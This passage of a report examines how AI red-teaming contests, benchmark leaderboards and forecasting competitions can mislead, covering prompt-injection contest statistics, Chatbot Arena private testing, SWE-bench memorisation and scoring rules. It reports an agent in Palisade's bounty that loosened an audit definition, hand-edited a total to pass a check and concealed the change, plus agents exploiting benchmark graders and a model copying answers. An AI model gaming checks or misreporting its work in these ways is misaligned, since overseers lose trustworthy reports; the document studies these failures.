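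The success rate per attempt averages good attacks with a much larger number of failures, but a real attacker can reuse whatever works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models those attacks had broken, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone who already has a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 should therefore expect to succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

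The failed reruns also show that the contest rewarded some luck. The organisers tested each attack once per model because there were too many to retest. If an attack works 10% of the time, a person who tries ten slight variations has a 65% chance of at least one success, and that one success counts as much as an attack that works every time.

### A few skilled attackers

Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the results. They identified five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models. In four of the five, a single person had contributed every attack. The largest group of attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

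A success rate can therefore change when a few people join or leave. If a contest has 10 experts who succeed on 10% of their attempts and 190 novices who succeed on 0.5%, and everyone makes the same number of attempts, the overall rate is just under 1%. If five experts leave, the rate falls to about 0.74%, and the model appears about a quarter safer.

This may already be a problem for comparisons over time. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that fewer people are now able and willing to attack the leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the company responded with beginners' challenges, training certificates and a $300,000 contest, its largest yet. The company also runs private contests for AI developers, in which vetted participants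 sign confidentiality agreements and sometimes attack models that lack safeguards.

In a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, attack success rates across 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%. The lowest rate was below the lowest in 2025, but different people attacked different models, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement is real.

### What the organisers could correct

To make the comparison between models fair, the organisers of the prompt-injection contest gave each model a random false name, different for each participant, and listed the models alphabetically by those names. Participants therefore couldn't single out a famous model, and the model at the top of the list varied from person to person. For the same reason, they removed exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and behaviour.

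Hiding the models' names seems to have worked. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of attackers and the success rate. The models' order also stayed much the same throughout the contest. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, at least where the gaps are large. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the analysis, also emphasises comparison. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* says that such results can help users understand the risks of the different models they might adopt.

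Hiding model names doesn't correct for the effect of when a model enters a contest. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 challenge late and faced only about 14,000 attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that o3's late entry may have inflated the 2.5% success rate of attacks against it, presumably because participants had already refined their attacks on other models.

Removing exact duplicates leaves reworded versions of the same attack in the data. Dziemian and colleagues kept these because they saw no clearly correct way to remove them. This makes some of the results look more precise than they are. For agents that use software tools, they report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. This interval would be reasonable if the roughly 90,000 attempts were independent, but many came from the same people using the same ideas.

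### Contests with judges

Judges can reward an unusual finding that a count of breaks would miss. At the DEF CON hacker conference in 2025, Gray Swan offered four prizes of $250 for the attacks that most impressed its judges. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33* told "speed demons" to relax, because the contest would reward creativity and persistence. OpenAI also used judges in its 2025 Kaggle challenge, which asked people to find faults in its open-weight model, which anyone can download. When judges decide, though, participants try to produce what they think the judges will like.

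The research group Palisade ran a judged contest for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended or unsafe goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the contest received 295 submissions in five weeks and gave nine awards, one of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250. Palisade wanted examples that would make people more aware of AI risks, so its eight criteria included "viral potential" and a threat that non-experts could easily grasp. Another criterion was that the misbehaviour should arise without contrived prompts, which is hard to combine with the demand for a striking story.

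In one entry that won $500, an agent had to audit a list of transactions and pass a final check. The check rejected any audit that found too few anomalies, and a bug made the report's total read zero. The agent loosened the definition of an anomaly, changed the total to five by hand and passed. It later fixed the bug but kept the looser definition, and didn't mention the change when questioned. The agent's conduct was bad, but the scenario's author had created a check that rewarded it.

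Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that participants could refine a scenario until it met the criteria, which is different from finding misbehaviour that nobody was trying to provoke. Someone who tries enough variations will probably see even rare misbehaviour at least once. Palisade ran every submission itself, which would expose most flukes, but a scenario that its author had adjusted until the agent misbehaved reliably would still pass.

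The nine winning submissions are therefore evidence that agents can behave in these ways, but they don't show how often agents do so. Palisade did not test variations of the prompts, but it published the submissions, including those that won nothing, so other researchers can use them to find out how much the misbehaviour depends on the wording.

### Instructions affect the results too

Participants also learn what to look for from the instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others left the definition to the tester. Incentives included fixed payments, prizes and appeals to help make AI safer.

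The researchers then tested the effect of the instructions. They rewrote five real sets, including one from Gray Swan and one from the UK AI Security Institute, for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. An AI model followed each version to write 100 attacks, which the researchers used against five other models or copies of the attacking model, for a total of 22,500 attempts.

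When instructions included examples of attacks or harmful behaviour, 21.7% of attempts succeeded, compared with 14.4% without examples. The success rate was lower when instructions defined harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7% without definitions. Naming a broad area of harm produced more successes than naming a narrower category within it. In a statistical model of the results, a typical change in the area of harm altered the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for a typical change in the AI model under attack.

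The evidence about examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence about the area of harm. The researchers compared instruction sets that already differed in other ways, rather than adding or removing examples themselves. They also didn't vary the incentives, and their attackers were AI models, which may respond to instructions differently from people competing for money.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions behind it. By the same argument, readers also need to know the prize schedule. Gray Swan published the full schedule for its 2025 challenge, so readers can at least see that contestants earned nothing for finding a second way to break the same model on the same behaviour.

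## How do benchmark leaderboards reward overclaiming?

Leaderboard scores usually come from a benchmark, a set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Developers often test their own models and choose which scores to publish, whereas outsiders produce the results of a red-teaming contest. Since a high rank can bring customers, a developer has a reason to test many times and publish only the best result.

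### The best of many tries

Suppose a developer has 27 equally good versions of a model. Each would score 1,200 points in a perfect test, but real scores vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 10 points because of luck, such as which questions come up. Any one version's score is as likely to be too low as too high, but if the developer tests all 27 and publishes the highest score, that score will almost certainly be too high.

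For N equally good versions whose scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the true value on average by

σ × N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is again the chance of a draw below x. Any of the N versions could come first, and one with luck x does so if the other N − 1 all fall below x.

| Versions tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard deviations | Published score if the true score is 1,200 and σ is 10 |
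|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,200 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1,206 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1,215 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 1,220 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1,222 |

Real versions usually differ in quality, so testing many also helps a developer find a good one. If their true scores also have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 results will be about 28 points above the average version's score. Half of that lead is luck, so the published score is still about 14 points too high.

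Repeated testing can inflate a safety score in the same way. Suppose attacks on a model succeed 5% of the time, and its developer runs a 200-attack test ten times. On average, the lowest of the ten success rates will be about 2.8%, so publishing only that one makes the model look almost twice as safe as it is.

### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this practice concerns Arena, then called Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two anonymous models' answers. On Arena's scale, a model rated 20 points above another should win about 53% of their contests.

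Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, combined data on 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants under false names and published the score of only one. They attributed 27 such variants to Meta before the release of its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on Arena's separate image ranking. The paper's conference abstract attributes the 27 only to "one provider". Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena.

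The team submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model to see how much luck affected the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 11 points. Two equal models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. The team also submitted two different variants of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097. Luck alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so Arena's voters probably preferred one variant.

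LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the scores of the identical copies were within the normal margin of error. That is true, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that margin.

LMArena's operators had a better objection to the claimed size of the effect. Singh and colleagues say in one place that testing 10 variants would raise the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 would raise it by about 50. Those gains would require the variants' scores to have standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. LMArena pointed out that the simulation's variance was an arbitrary choice, and estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. It also noted that the inflation shrinks as new votes arrive. Once a model has received as many new votes as the developer used to select it, half of the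 inflation remains.

But fresh votes correct only for luck. In April 2025, Arena said that the Llama 4 model on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). More votes would have measured that model's appeal more precisely, but would have revealed little about the different version Meta released to the public.

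Arena has since tightened its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, as of April 2026 Arena marks the score of any model that a developer tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has received enough fresh votes after release. If Arena lists a model shortly before its public release, the developer must confirm in writing that the listed and released versions are identical. But developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't like. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every result and to limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time.

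### Training on the test

A developer can also raise a score by training a model on the test questions or on very similar ones. Developers whose models appear often on Arena receive many of its users' questions. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When the researchers increased the share of Arena data in a model's training data from 0 to 70%, the model's win rate on a related benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that this benchmark has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how far the model would have risen on Arena itself.

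Developers can also train models on the test by accident, because they use huge amounts of text from the internet. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from public software projects, and the solutions are public too. OpenAI released it in 2024, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons.

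OpenAI tested three leading models, one of its own and one each from Anthropic and Google, to see whether they had memorized the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original solution or the exact wording of some problems. The company also asked engineers to review 138 problems that one of its older models had not solved consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions.

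The 59.4% figure covers only the problems OpenAI reviewed, all of which had proved difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem would score about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%. A model near the top of the ranking could therefore gain mainly by remembering details that the problem descriptions left out.

These faults matter for safety as well as marketing, because OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous software engineering under its Preparedness Framework. Memorised answers make a model look more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less so.

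### Visible tests and favourable settings

A model can fit its work too closely to the examples it is given, even if it has never seen the test. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. The models could check their work against some cases, but other cases stayed hidden until the end. On the 21 tasks that allowed a comparison, scores averaged 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones.

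Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the largest gap, at 35 points. It would have ranked fifth instead of eighth on a leaderboard based on the visible cases. The order of the models otherwise changed little, so visible tests distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Some of the gap came from hidden cases designed to test new conditions. On five tasks where the two sets of cases were alike, the gap was at most 3.1 points.

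Cole and colleagues also asked the models to predict their hidden scores, and the predictions were 21 points too high on average. A developer who relied on a model's account of its own work would therefore have overclaimed without meaning to.

Each model attempted every task eight times, which shows how much a developer could gain by reporting only the best attempts.

| Model | Average of eight attempts | Best attempt at each task |
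|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% |

If OpenAI published Astra's best attempts beside Fable's average, Astra would appear to be ahead. The best attempts are real, but a customer who runs the model once should expect its average result. A customer could also run it several times and choose the attempt that did best on the visible cases, which recovered about half of the gain over the average.

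The time limit also affected which model ranked first. Astra led Fable by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full time, but Fable led by 10 points at the full limit. Either developer could truthfully claim first place by choosing a limit at which its model led.

### Agents that exploit the grader

An AI agent can sometimes get a high score without doing the task, for example by finding a stored answer or interfering with the program that marks its work. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor to look for flaws that allow this in ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 and got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks.

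The audit shows what is possible but doesn't measure how often models do it. Wang and colleagues do cite one model, IQuest-Coder-V1, which had a claimed score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. It had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories, and without those its score would have been about 61%. The AI company Poolside reported in its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) that models could find leaked solutions in all four of the agent benchmarks it used. Poolside removed the solutions stored in the test files before testing its own models, and found no significant cheating in their runs.

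OWE-Bench ran its final grader separately from the agent, and no attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. Cole and colleagues found attempts to exploit the tasks or the grader in 38 of 2,912 trials. Eight of those trials earned some credit, which the team set to zero, and no model's rank changed. Good isolation therefore seems to protect the grader, though one that runs in the same place as the agent may be much easier to fool.

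### Safety scores that measure capability

A safety score can be accurate and still support an exaggerated claim if it mostly measures how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this possibility using dozens of models. They combined each model's results on twelve general benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and reasoning, into a capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability. The resulting correlation can range from 100% for the same ranking to −100% for the reverse.

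| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

For comparison, the correlation between the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, is about 82%. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report better results on ETHICS or TruthfulQA, and present the improvement as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. In the last two rows, however, more capable models tended to behave worse.

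Even a measure of calibration can mislead in this way. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on the same questions, because a model can improve its score by knowing more answers as well as by judging better which answers it knows. A measure of calibration error alone had only a 20% correlation with accuracy.

When a benchmark correlates highly with general capability, a better score is weak evidence that the developer did safety work beyond improving the model in general. The benchmark may still be relevant to safety, because a more capable model may make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

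Later work suggests that some safety benchmarks, though not all, still track capability. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. One safety measure that tracked capability was the accuracy score of BBQ, a social bias test that is often the only one companies report when they announce new models. In a typical BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

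### Choosing among safety scores

Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks with the same stated subject, such as bias or refusing dangerous requests, often ranked models quite differently. They don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made, since safety has many aspects. But a developer who can choose which result to publish benefits from these differences. If ten equally safe models take five unrelated tests, each model has a 41% chance of coming first on at least one.

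Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found similar disagreement among tests of AI agents. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, and near the bottom at resisting hidden instructions on a third test. Its AgentHarm result may partly reflect limited ability rather than caution, because the study's safety score gave credit for any failure to complete a harmful task, whether or not the model refused.

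R-Judge has a more basic fault. It asks a model to label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. If π is the share of unsafe records, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

F1 = 2π / (1 + π) = 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.690

In tests by Wang and colleagues, five of 21 real models scored less than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A score that weights both kinds of record equally would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

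A leaderboard that counts only refusals of dangerous requests can overstate how well a model performs, because it leaves out refusals of harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that models that refused more dangerous requests tended to refuse more harmless ones too, so a leaderboard needs to show both results.

There seems to be no published case of a developer testing dozens of variants on a safety leaderboard and publishing only the safest result. The weaknesses of the tests are better documented. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed safety benchmarks and found that 68% tested only single exchanges with a model, whereas many real failures would occur in long interactions. Some developers of safety benchmarks doubt that such scores mean much, according to interviews in *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026). Companies also run safety tests that don't use benchmarks.

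### Hidden test sets

The usual defence against tuning a model to a test is to hide the part that decides the ranking. Kaggle, for example, splits its test data in two. Entrants see their scores on one part during the competition, and Kaggle ranks them on the other at the end.

This seems to work well. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Even among the best entries, the public score was typically inflated by less than one percentage point of accuracy, if at all. The exceptions mostly had unusual data, such as a public test set of only 90 examples. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) cites similar evidence from ImageNet, an image benchmark. After years of heavy use of the benchmark, models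 still ranked in nearly the same order on new pictures.

Repeated testing by ordinary Kaggle competitors did little harm, but they had little to gain from inflating the public score because the private score decided the prize. The study also doesn't cover leaked answers or agents that exploit the grader. Fixing those problems requires changing the benchmark itself. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* reports that automated repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks.

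### Publishing every result, with error bars

Developers can still inflate their results on a hidden test if they can see many private scores and publish only the best one. An organiser can remove the luck by testing the chosen model again on fresh data and publishing only the second score. Publishing every result, as Singh and colleagues recommend, would show readers how many tries a developer had.

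Error bars help readers avoid taking small differences seriously. On OWE-Bench, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored within 3 points of each other, but each result has a margin of error of about 5 to 8 points. Their order could easily change with another set of tasks.

But error bars don't correct for selecting the highest score. In the example with 27 equally good versions, the usual 95% interval around a score extends about 20 points either way. The interval around the highest score would miss the true value about half the time, instead of 5%.

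### The Ladder

A leaderboard can also reveal less to competitors while a contest is under way. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a competitor without any skill could exploit detailed feedback. In a test with yes-or-no answers, the competitor submits hundreds of random answer sheets, keeps those that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each question. With 4,000 questions and 400 random submissions, the combined entry would score about 57%, but it would do no better than a coin toss on new questions.

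One remedy, the Ladder, changes a competitor's displayed score only when a submission beats their previous best by more than a set step. The table shows how this works with a step of one point.

| Submission | Actual score on the test | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 70 |
| 2 | 70.6 | 70 |
| 3 | 71.4 | 71 |
| 4 | 71.2 | 71 |
| 5 | 72.8 | 73 |

The competitor doesn't find out whether the second submission is slightly better than the first or just luckier. Rounding the displayed scores to the nearest step hides further detail. Another version of the Ladder sets the step from the statistical uncertainty in the difference between two submissions, so the organiser doesn't have to choose it.

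With k submissions and n test examples, the error in Kaggle's public scores can grow in proportion to √(k/n), while the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). For a test with 4,000 examples, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies the first expression by ten but raises the second by about 11%. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack, Kaggle's scores became strongly inflated, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance.

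They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest. The Ladder changed the order of the top ten only slightly, which suggests that it does little harm when nobody is cheating. Only two of the next nine entries differed significantly from the leader.

The Ladder can't eliminate best-of-N inflation. Blum and Hardt prove that, in the worst case, no method can reduce the error below the order of √(log(k)/n). The Ladder also assumes that each competitor has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so someone with ten accounts could force the organiser to collect about ten times as much test data.

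## Which contest rules make honest probabilities the best strategy?

A sponsor who wants honest probabilities can drop the single prize and pay every forecaster in proportion to a proper score. Anna, who thinks outsiders have an 80% chance of breaking a model's safeguards, would then earn less on average if she exaggerated, and she would earn nothing extra for beating Ben.

However, most of the money buys very little information. Suppose 100 forecasters answer 100 questions each and the sponsor has $10,000, enough to pay a dollar for every perfect forecast. Someone who reports 50% every time earns $75 without reading the questions. An expert who knows which events have an 80% chance and which have a 20% chance earns $84 on average. The sponsor could pay only for doing better than a 50% report, but then unlucky forecasters would owe money, and cancelling their debts would again give people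 a reason to gamble.

Dividing a fixed sum in proportion to the scores doesn't work either. Suppose Anna and Ben share $100 this way and Ben reports a 90% chance that the safeguards will break. Ben scores 0.99 if they break but only 0.19 if they hold, so the same increase in Anna's score gets her a larger share of the money if they hold. Her best report is therefore about 72%, not the 80% she believes. Witkowski and colleagues rejected this rule because it pushes forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

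Payment dates matter too. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) shows that a proper score stops being proper for people who value later payments less, because discounting gives one outcome more weight than the other. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 20% chance of an event that would happen either now or not at all, and the sponsor pays at once if it happens but after five years if it doesn't. A forecaster who discounts money by 10% a year would do best to report about 29%. Paying everyone on the same date, whatever the outcome, would solve this.

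### A lottery in place of a winner

Witkowski and colleagues found a way to keep the single prize by awarding it through a lottery. They call their rule the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF. With n forecasters and one question, each forecaster wins with probability

(1/n) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

Everyone starts with an equal chance of winning, which goes up or down depending on how they score compared with the others. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so no chance can be negative, and the chances always add up to 1.

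If Anna reports 80% and Ben reports 90%, Anna's chance of winning is 48.5% if the safeguards break and 58.5% if they hold. She thinks they are 80% likely to break, so she puts her overall chance at 50.5%. The table compares this with a contest in which the highest score wins.

| Anna's report | Her chance if the highest score wins | Her chance under ELF |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 46.0% |
| 80% (honest) | 20% | 50.5% |
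| 95% | 80% | 49.4% |
| 100% | 80% | 48.5% |

Anna's report changes only her own score, and each extra point raises her chance of winning by the same amount, so the forecast with the best expected score also gives her the best chance. This holds whatever she believes about her rivals, even if she thinks they know more than she does.

ELF also works for people who dislike risk. Under direct payment, a cautious forecaster might move their report towards 50%, which earns 75 cents whatever happens. In a lottery for one prize, even a cautious forecaster does best by maximising the chance of winning it.

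With a $10,000 prize and 100 forecasters, raising an average score from 0.75 to 0.84 adds about $9 to a forecaster's expected winnings under ELF. Paying forecasters directly by score from the same budget would add the same amount, so ELF doesn't increase the reward for careful research. It differs in that the sponsor makes only one payment and can advertise a $10,000 prize.

### How close it is to a coin toss

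ELF makes honesty the best strategy, but skill hardly affects who wins. In a contest with n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster facing 99 people who are always completely wrong would win only 2% of the time. Adding questions doesn't raise this limit, because ELF averages each person's chances over all the questions.

This may be unavoidable in small contests. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, and under some technical conditions, any rule that is better than ELF at picking the more accurate forecaster must either fail to make honesty strictly the best strategy or sometimes favour the less accurate forecaster.

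ELF also needs a score with a lower limit, which rules out the logarithmic rule. Metaculus uses logarithmic scores but restricts probabilities on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so it could in principle rescale the scores for ELF. However, the range of scores would be so wide that ordinary differences in accuracy would barely change anyone's chance of winning.

A nearly random winner may be acceptable to a company that needs fifty honest forecasts before it releases a model, but it is a serious fault in a contest meant to find talented forecasters.

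### One lottery for each question

Witkowski and colleagues therefore designed a second version, I-ELF, which holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Better forecasters win slightly more lotteries, so with enough questions the best forecaster almost certainly comes first. The organiser can also rank everyone by lottery wins, but must not draw any lottery until all the forecasts are in.

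I-ELF can need a very large number of questions to pick the better forecaster reliably. When the highest score wins, someone who knows the true probabilities beats MacKay's forecaster, who is always 10 percentage points off, about 84% of the time over 100 questions. Under I-ELF, that person wins 54% of the time over 100 questions and 58% over 400. Reaching 84% would take about 10,000 questions.

I-ELF also guarantees honesty only if forecasters think the questions are independent, meaning that news about one would not change their beliefs about another. Suppose three models share one safeguard, and outsiders will break either all three or none. Anna thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, while Ben reports 100% for each model. Whoever wins at least two of the three lotteries gets the prize.

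If Anna reports 50% for the second and third models, she and Ben split those two lotteries 47% of the time when the safeguard breaks, but only 22% of the time when it holds. The first lottery decides the contest only if they split the other two, so it is about twice as likely to matter when the safeguard breaks. Anna's best report for the first model is therefore 68%, although she believes 50%. The original ELF doesn't have this problem because it never counts wins across questions.

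### Giving up a little honesty

Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters*, calculated how many questions a contest needs to pick a nearly optimal forecaster. For I-ELF, which they call ELF, the number is proportional to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. They found that for a rule that is only approximately honest, the number is proportional to log n, which grows much more slowly.

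One such rule is Multiplicative Weights, a standard method from machine learning. It also draws the winner at random, with each forecaster's chance proportional to

exp(η × total score)

The organiser chooses η. When it is close to zero, all forecasters have nearly the same chance of winning, and when it is large, the highest scorer nearly always wins. Frongillo and colleagues prove that, for any η below 0.25, reporting a probability more than 4η away from one's belief is always a mistake. This is because, when η is small, one question changes a forecaster's chance of winning almost in proportion to the score on it.

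Their formulas give the following numbers of questions as enough for a 95% chance of a good winner, meaning someone whose mean squared error against the true probabilities is within 0.1 of the best forecaster's.

| Forecasters | Highest score, if all are honest | I-ELF | Multiplicative Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,060 | 30,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 | 1,520 | 444,000 | 166,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,980 | 5.6 million | 212,000 |

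This standard is lenient, since the winner could be off by about 32 percentage points on a typical question even if the best forecaster were perfect. A real contest might need far fewer questions, because these numbers are sufficient but not necessary. But Frongillo and colleagues also show that I-ELF has a weakness in large contests. With 1,000 forecasters, it would need more than about 1,700 questions even if one forecaster were perfect and the rest always wrong, because with fewer, one of the other 999 would probably win more lotteries by luck.

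For comparison, they count 442 forecasters and 2,278 events in Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest. The 2,278 events are all the possible pairings of 68 teams, but a knockout tournament with that many teams has only 67 games.

Multiplicative Weights therefore has an advantage only in large contests. In a contest of ordinary length, the organizer still has to choose between limiting misreporting and favoring the higher scorer. The table assumes an η of 0.0025, which limits useful misreporting to 1 percentage point, but someone who scores 5 points more than a single rival then wins only 50.3% of the time. Raising η to 0.1 increases this to 62%, but the theorem then limits useful misreporting only to 40 percentage points.

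Frongillo and colleagues also note that people may waste time looking for small advantages when a rule makes honesty only approximately the best strategy. A smaller η makes this less worthwhile but requires more questions. If the formula is hard to explain, an organiser could instead add suitable random noise to each person's total and pick the highest result. Frongillo and colleagues show that this works about as well.

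### Questions that depend on each other

Their proof assumes that forecasters treat the questions as independent. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) relaxes this assumption. Its main example is local elections, where results within one state tend to move together but have less effect on results elsewhere. If each question depends strongly on at most b questions, counting itself, and only weakly on the rest, the number of questions needed grows with b². Blocks of ten would require about 100 times as many questions as blocks of one.

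No rule can make honest probabilities the best strategy if there is no limit on how much the events depend on each other. Suppose slow and fast AI progress are equally likely, and every event in a tournament has a 25% chance of happening if progress is slow and a 75% chance if it is fast. An honest forecaster reports 50% on everything. If one rival reports 25% throughout and another reports 75%, then with enough questions one of them will almost certainly beat the honest forecaster. Adding questions about AI doesn't help, because they all depend on how fast AI progresses.

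### Scoring against the best of the crowd

Srinivasan and colleagues took a different approach in WOMAC, short for Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd. It has no lottery. It replaces the outcome of each question, which depends partly on luck, with an estimate of the true probability based on the other forecasters. To score Anna on one question, the organiser

1. sets aside all of Anna's forecasts and the outcome of that question;
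2. finds the other forecasters who did best on the remaining questions, for example the top 5%;
3. averages their forecasts for the question;
4. squares the difference between that average and Anna's forecast.

The organiser repeats this for every question and every forecaster, and the forecaster with the lowest total wins. A more elaborate version uses a statistical model to set the weight given to each of the others.

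Suppose an event with a 5% chance happens. A forecaster who reported 6% gets a squared error of 0.88, while one who reported 30% gets only 0.49. WOMAC instead measures each forecast against the average of the best other forecasters. If that average is 4%, the errors are 0.0004 and 0.07, so the better forecast ranks first despite the unlucky outcome. This reduces the role of chance, which let mediocre forecasters win in Aldous's simulations.

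Srinivasan and colleagues tested WOMAC on the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest (50 questions and the 1,683 people who answered all of them) and IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition (they used 58 questions and 304 forecasters). They scored everyone on a random set of questions and checked how well the scores predicted accuracy on ten other questions. They repeated this 150 times for each set size.

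WOMAC scores predicted later accuracy better than ordinary scores in both tournaments, though the advantage was smaller in the second. This advantage shrank somewhat as the number of questions increased. The exact share of forecasters in the reference group made little difference.

These tests are good evidence that WOMAC is better at identifying skilled forecasters when there are few questions. They can't show whether it makes people report honestly, because the forecasters had entered contests with ordinary scoring and didn't know about WOMAC. The theory doesn't settle this either, because the proof of honesty applies only when forecasts are scored against the true probabilities, and WOMAC has to estimate those.

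### The danger of rewarding agreement

If contestants are scored against other forecasters' predictions, they may try to predict those forecasts instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this unlikely, because WOMAC chooses the reference group by its accuracy on real outcomes. A contestant who thinks the best of the other forecasters are well informed can expect their forecasts to be close to the truth, and so has little reason to report dishonestly.

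That is a reasonable answer when everyone has similar information. But WOMAC, like reciprocal scoring, fails when someone has private information. Suppose the best forecasters all give a model a 10% chance of a serious security failure, but an employee who has seen confidential tests believes the chance is 60%.

| The employee's report | Expected squared error against the outcome | Squared error against the group's 10% |
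|---|---|---|
| 60% (honest) | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0 |

Unlike ordinary scoring, WOMAC rewards the employee for hiding the danger rather than revealing it. For a sponsor trying to discover risks, this is a worse fault than picking the wrong winner, because the employee's private warning may be the most valuable report in the contest.

WOMAC is better protected against a crowd that is wrong across many questions. If most forecasters underestimate AI progress but a few don't, those few will enter the reference group based on the outcomes of the other questions.

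### Colluders and duplicate accounts

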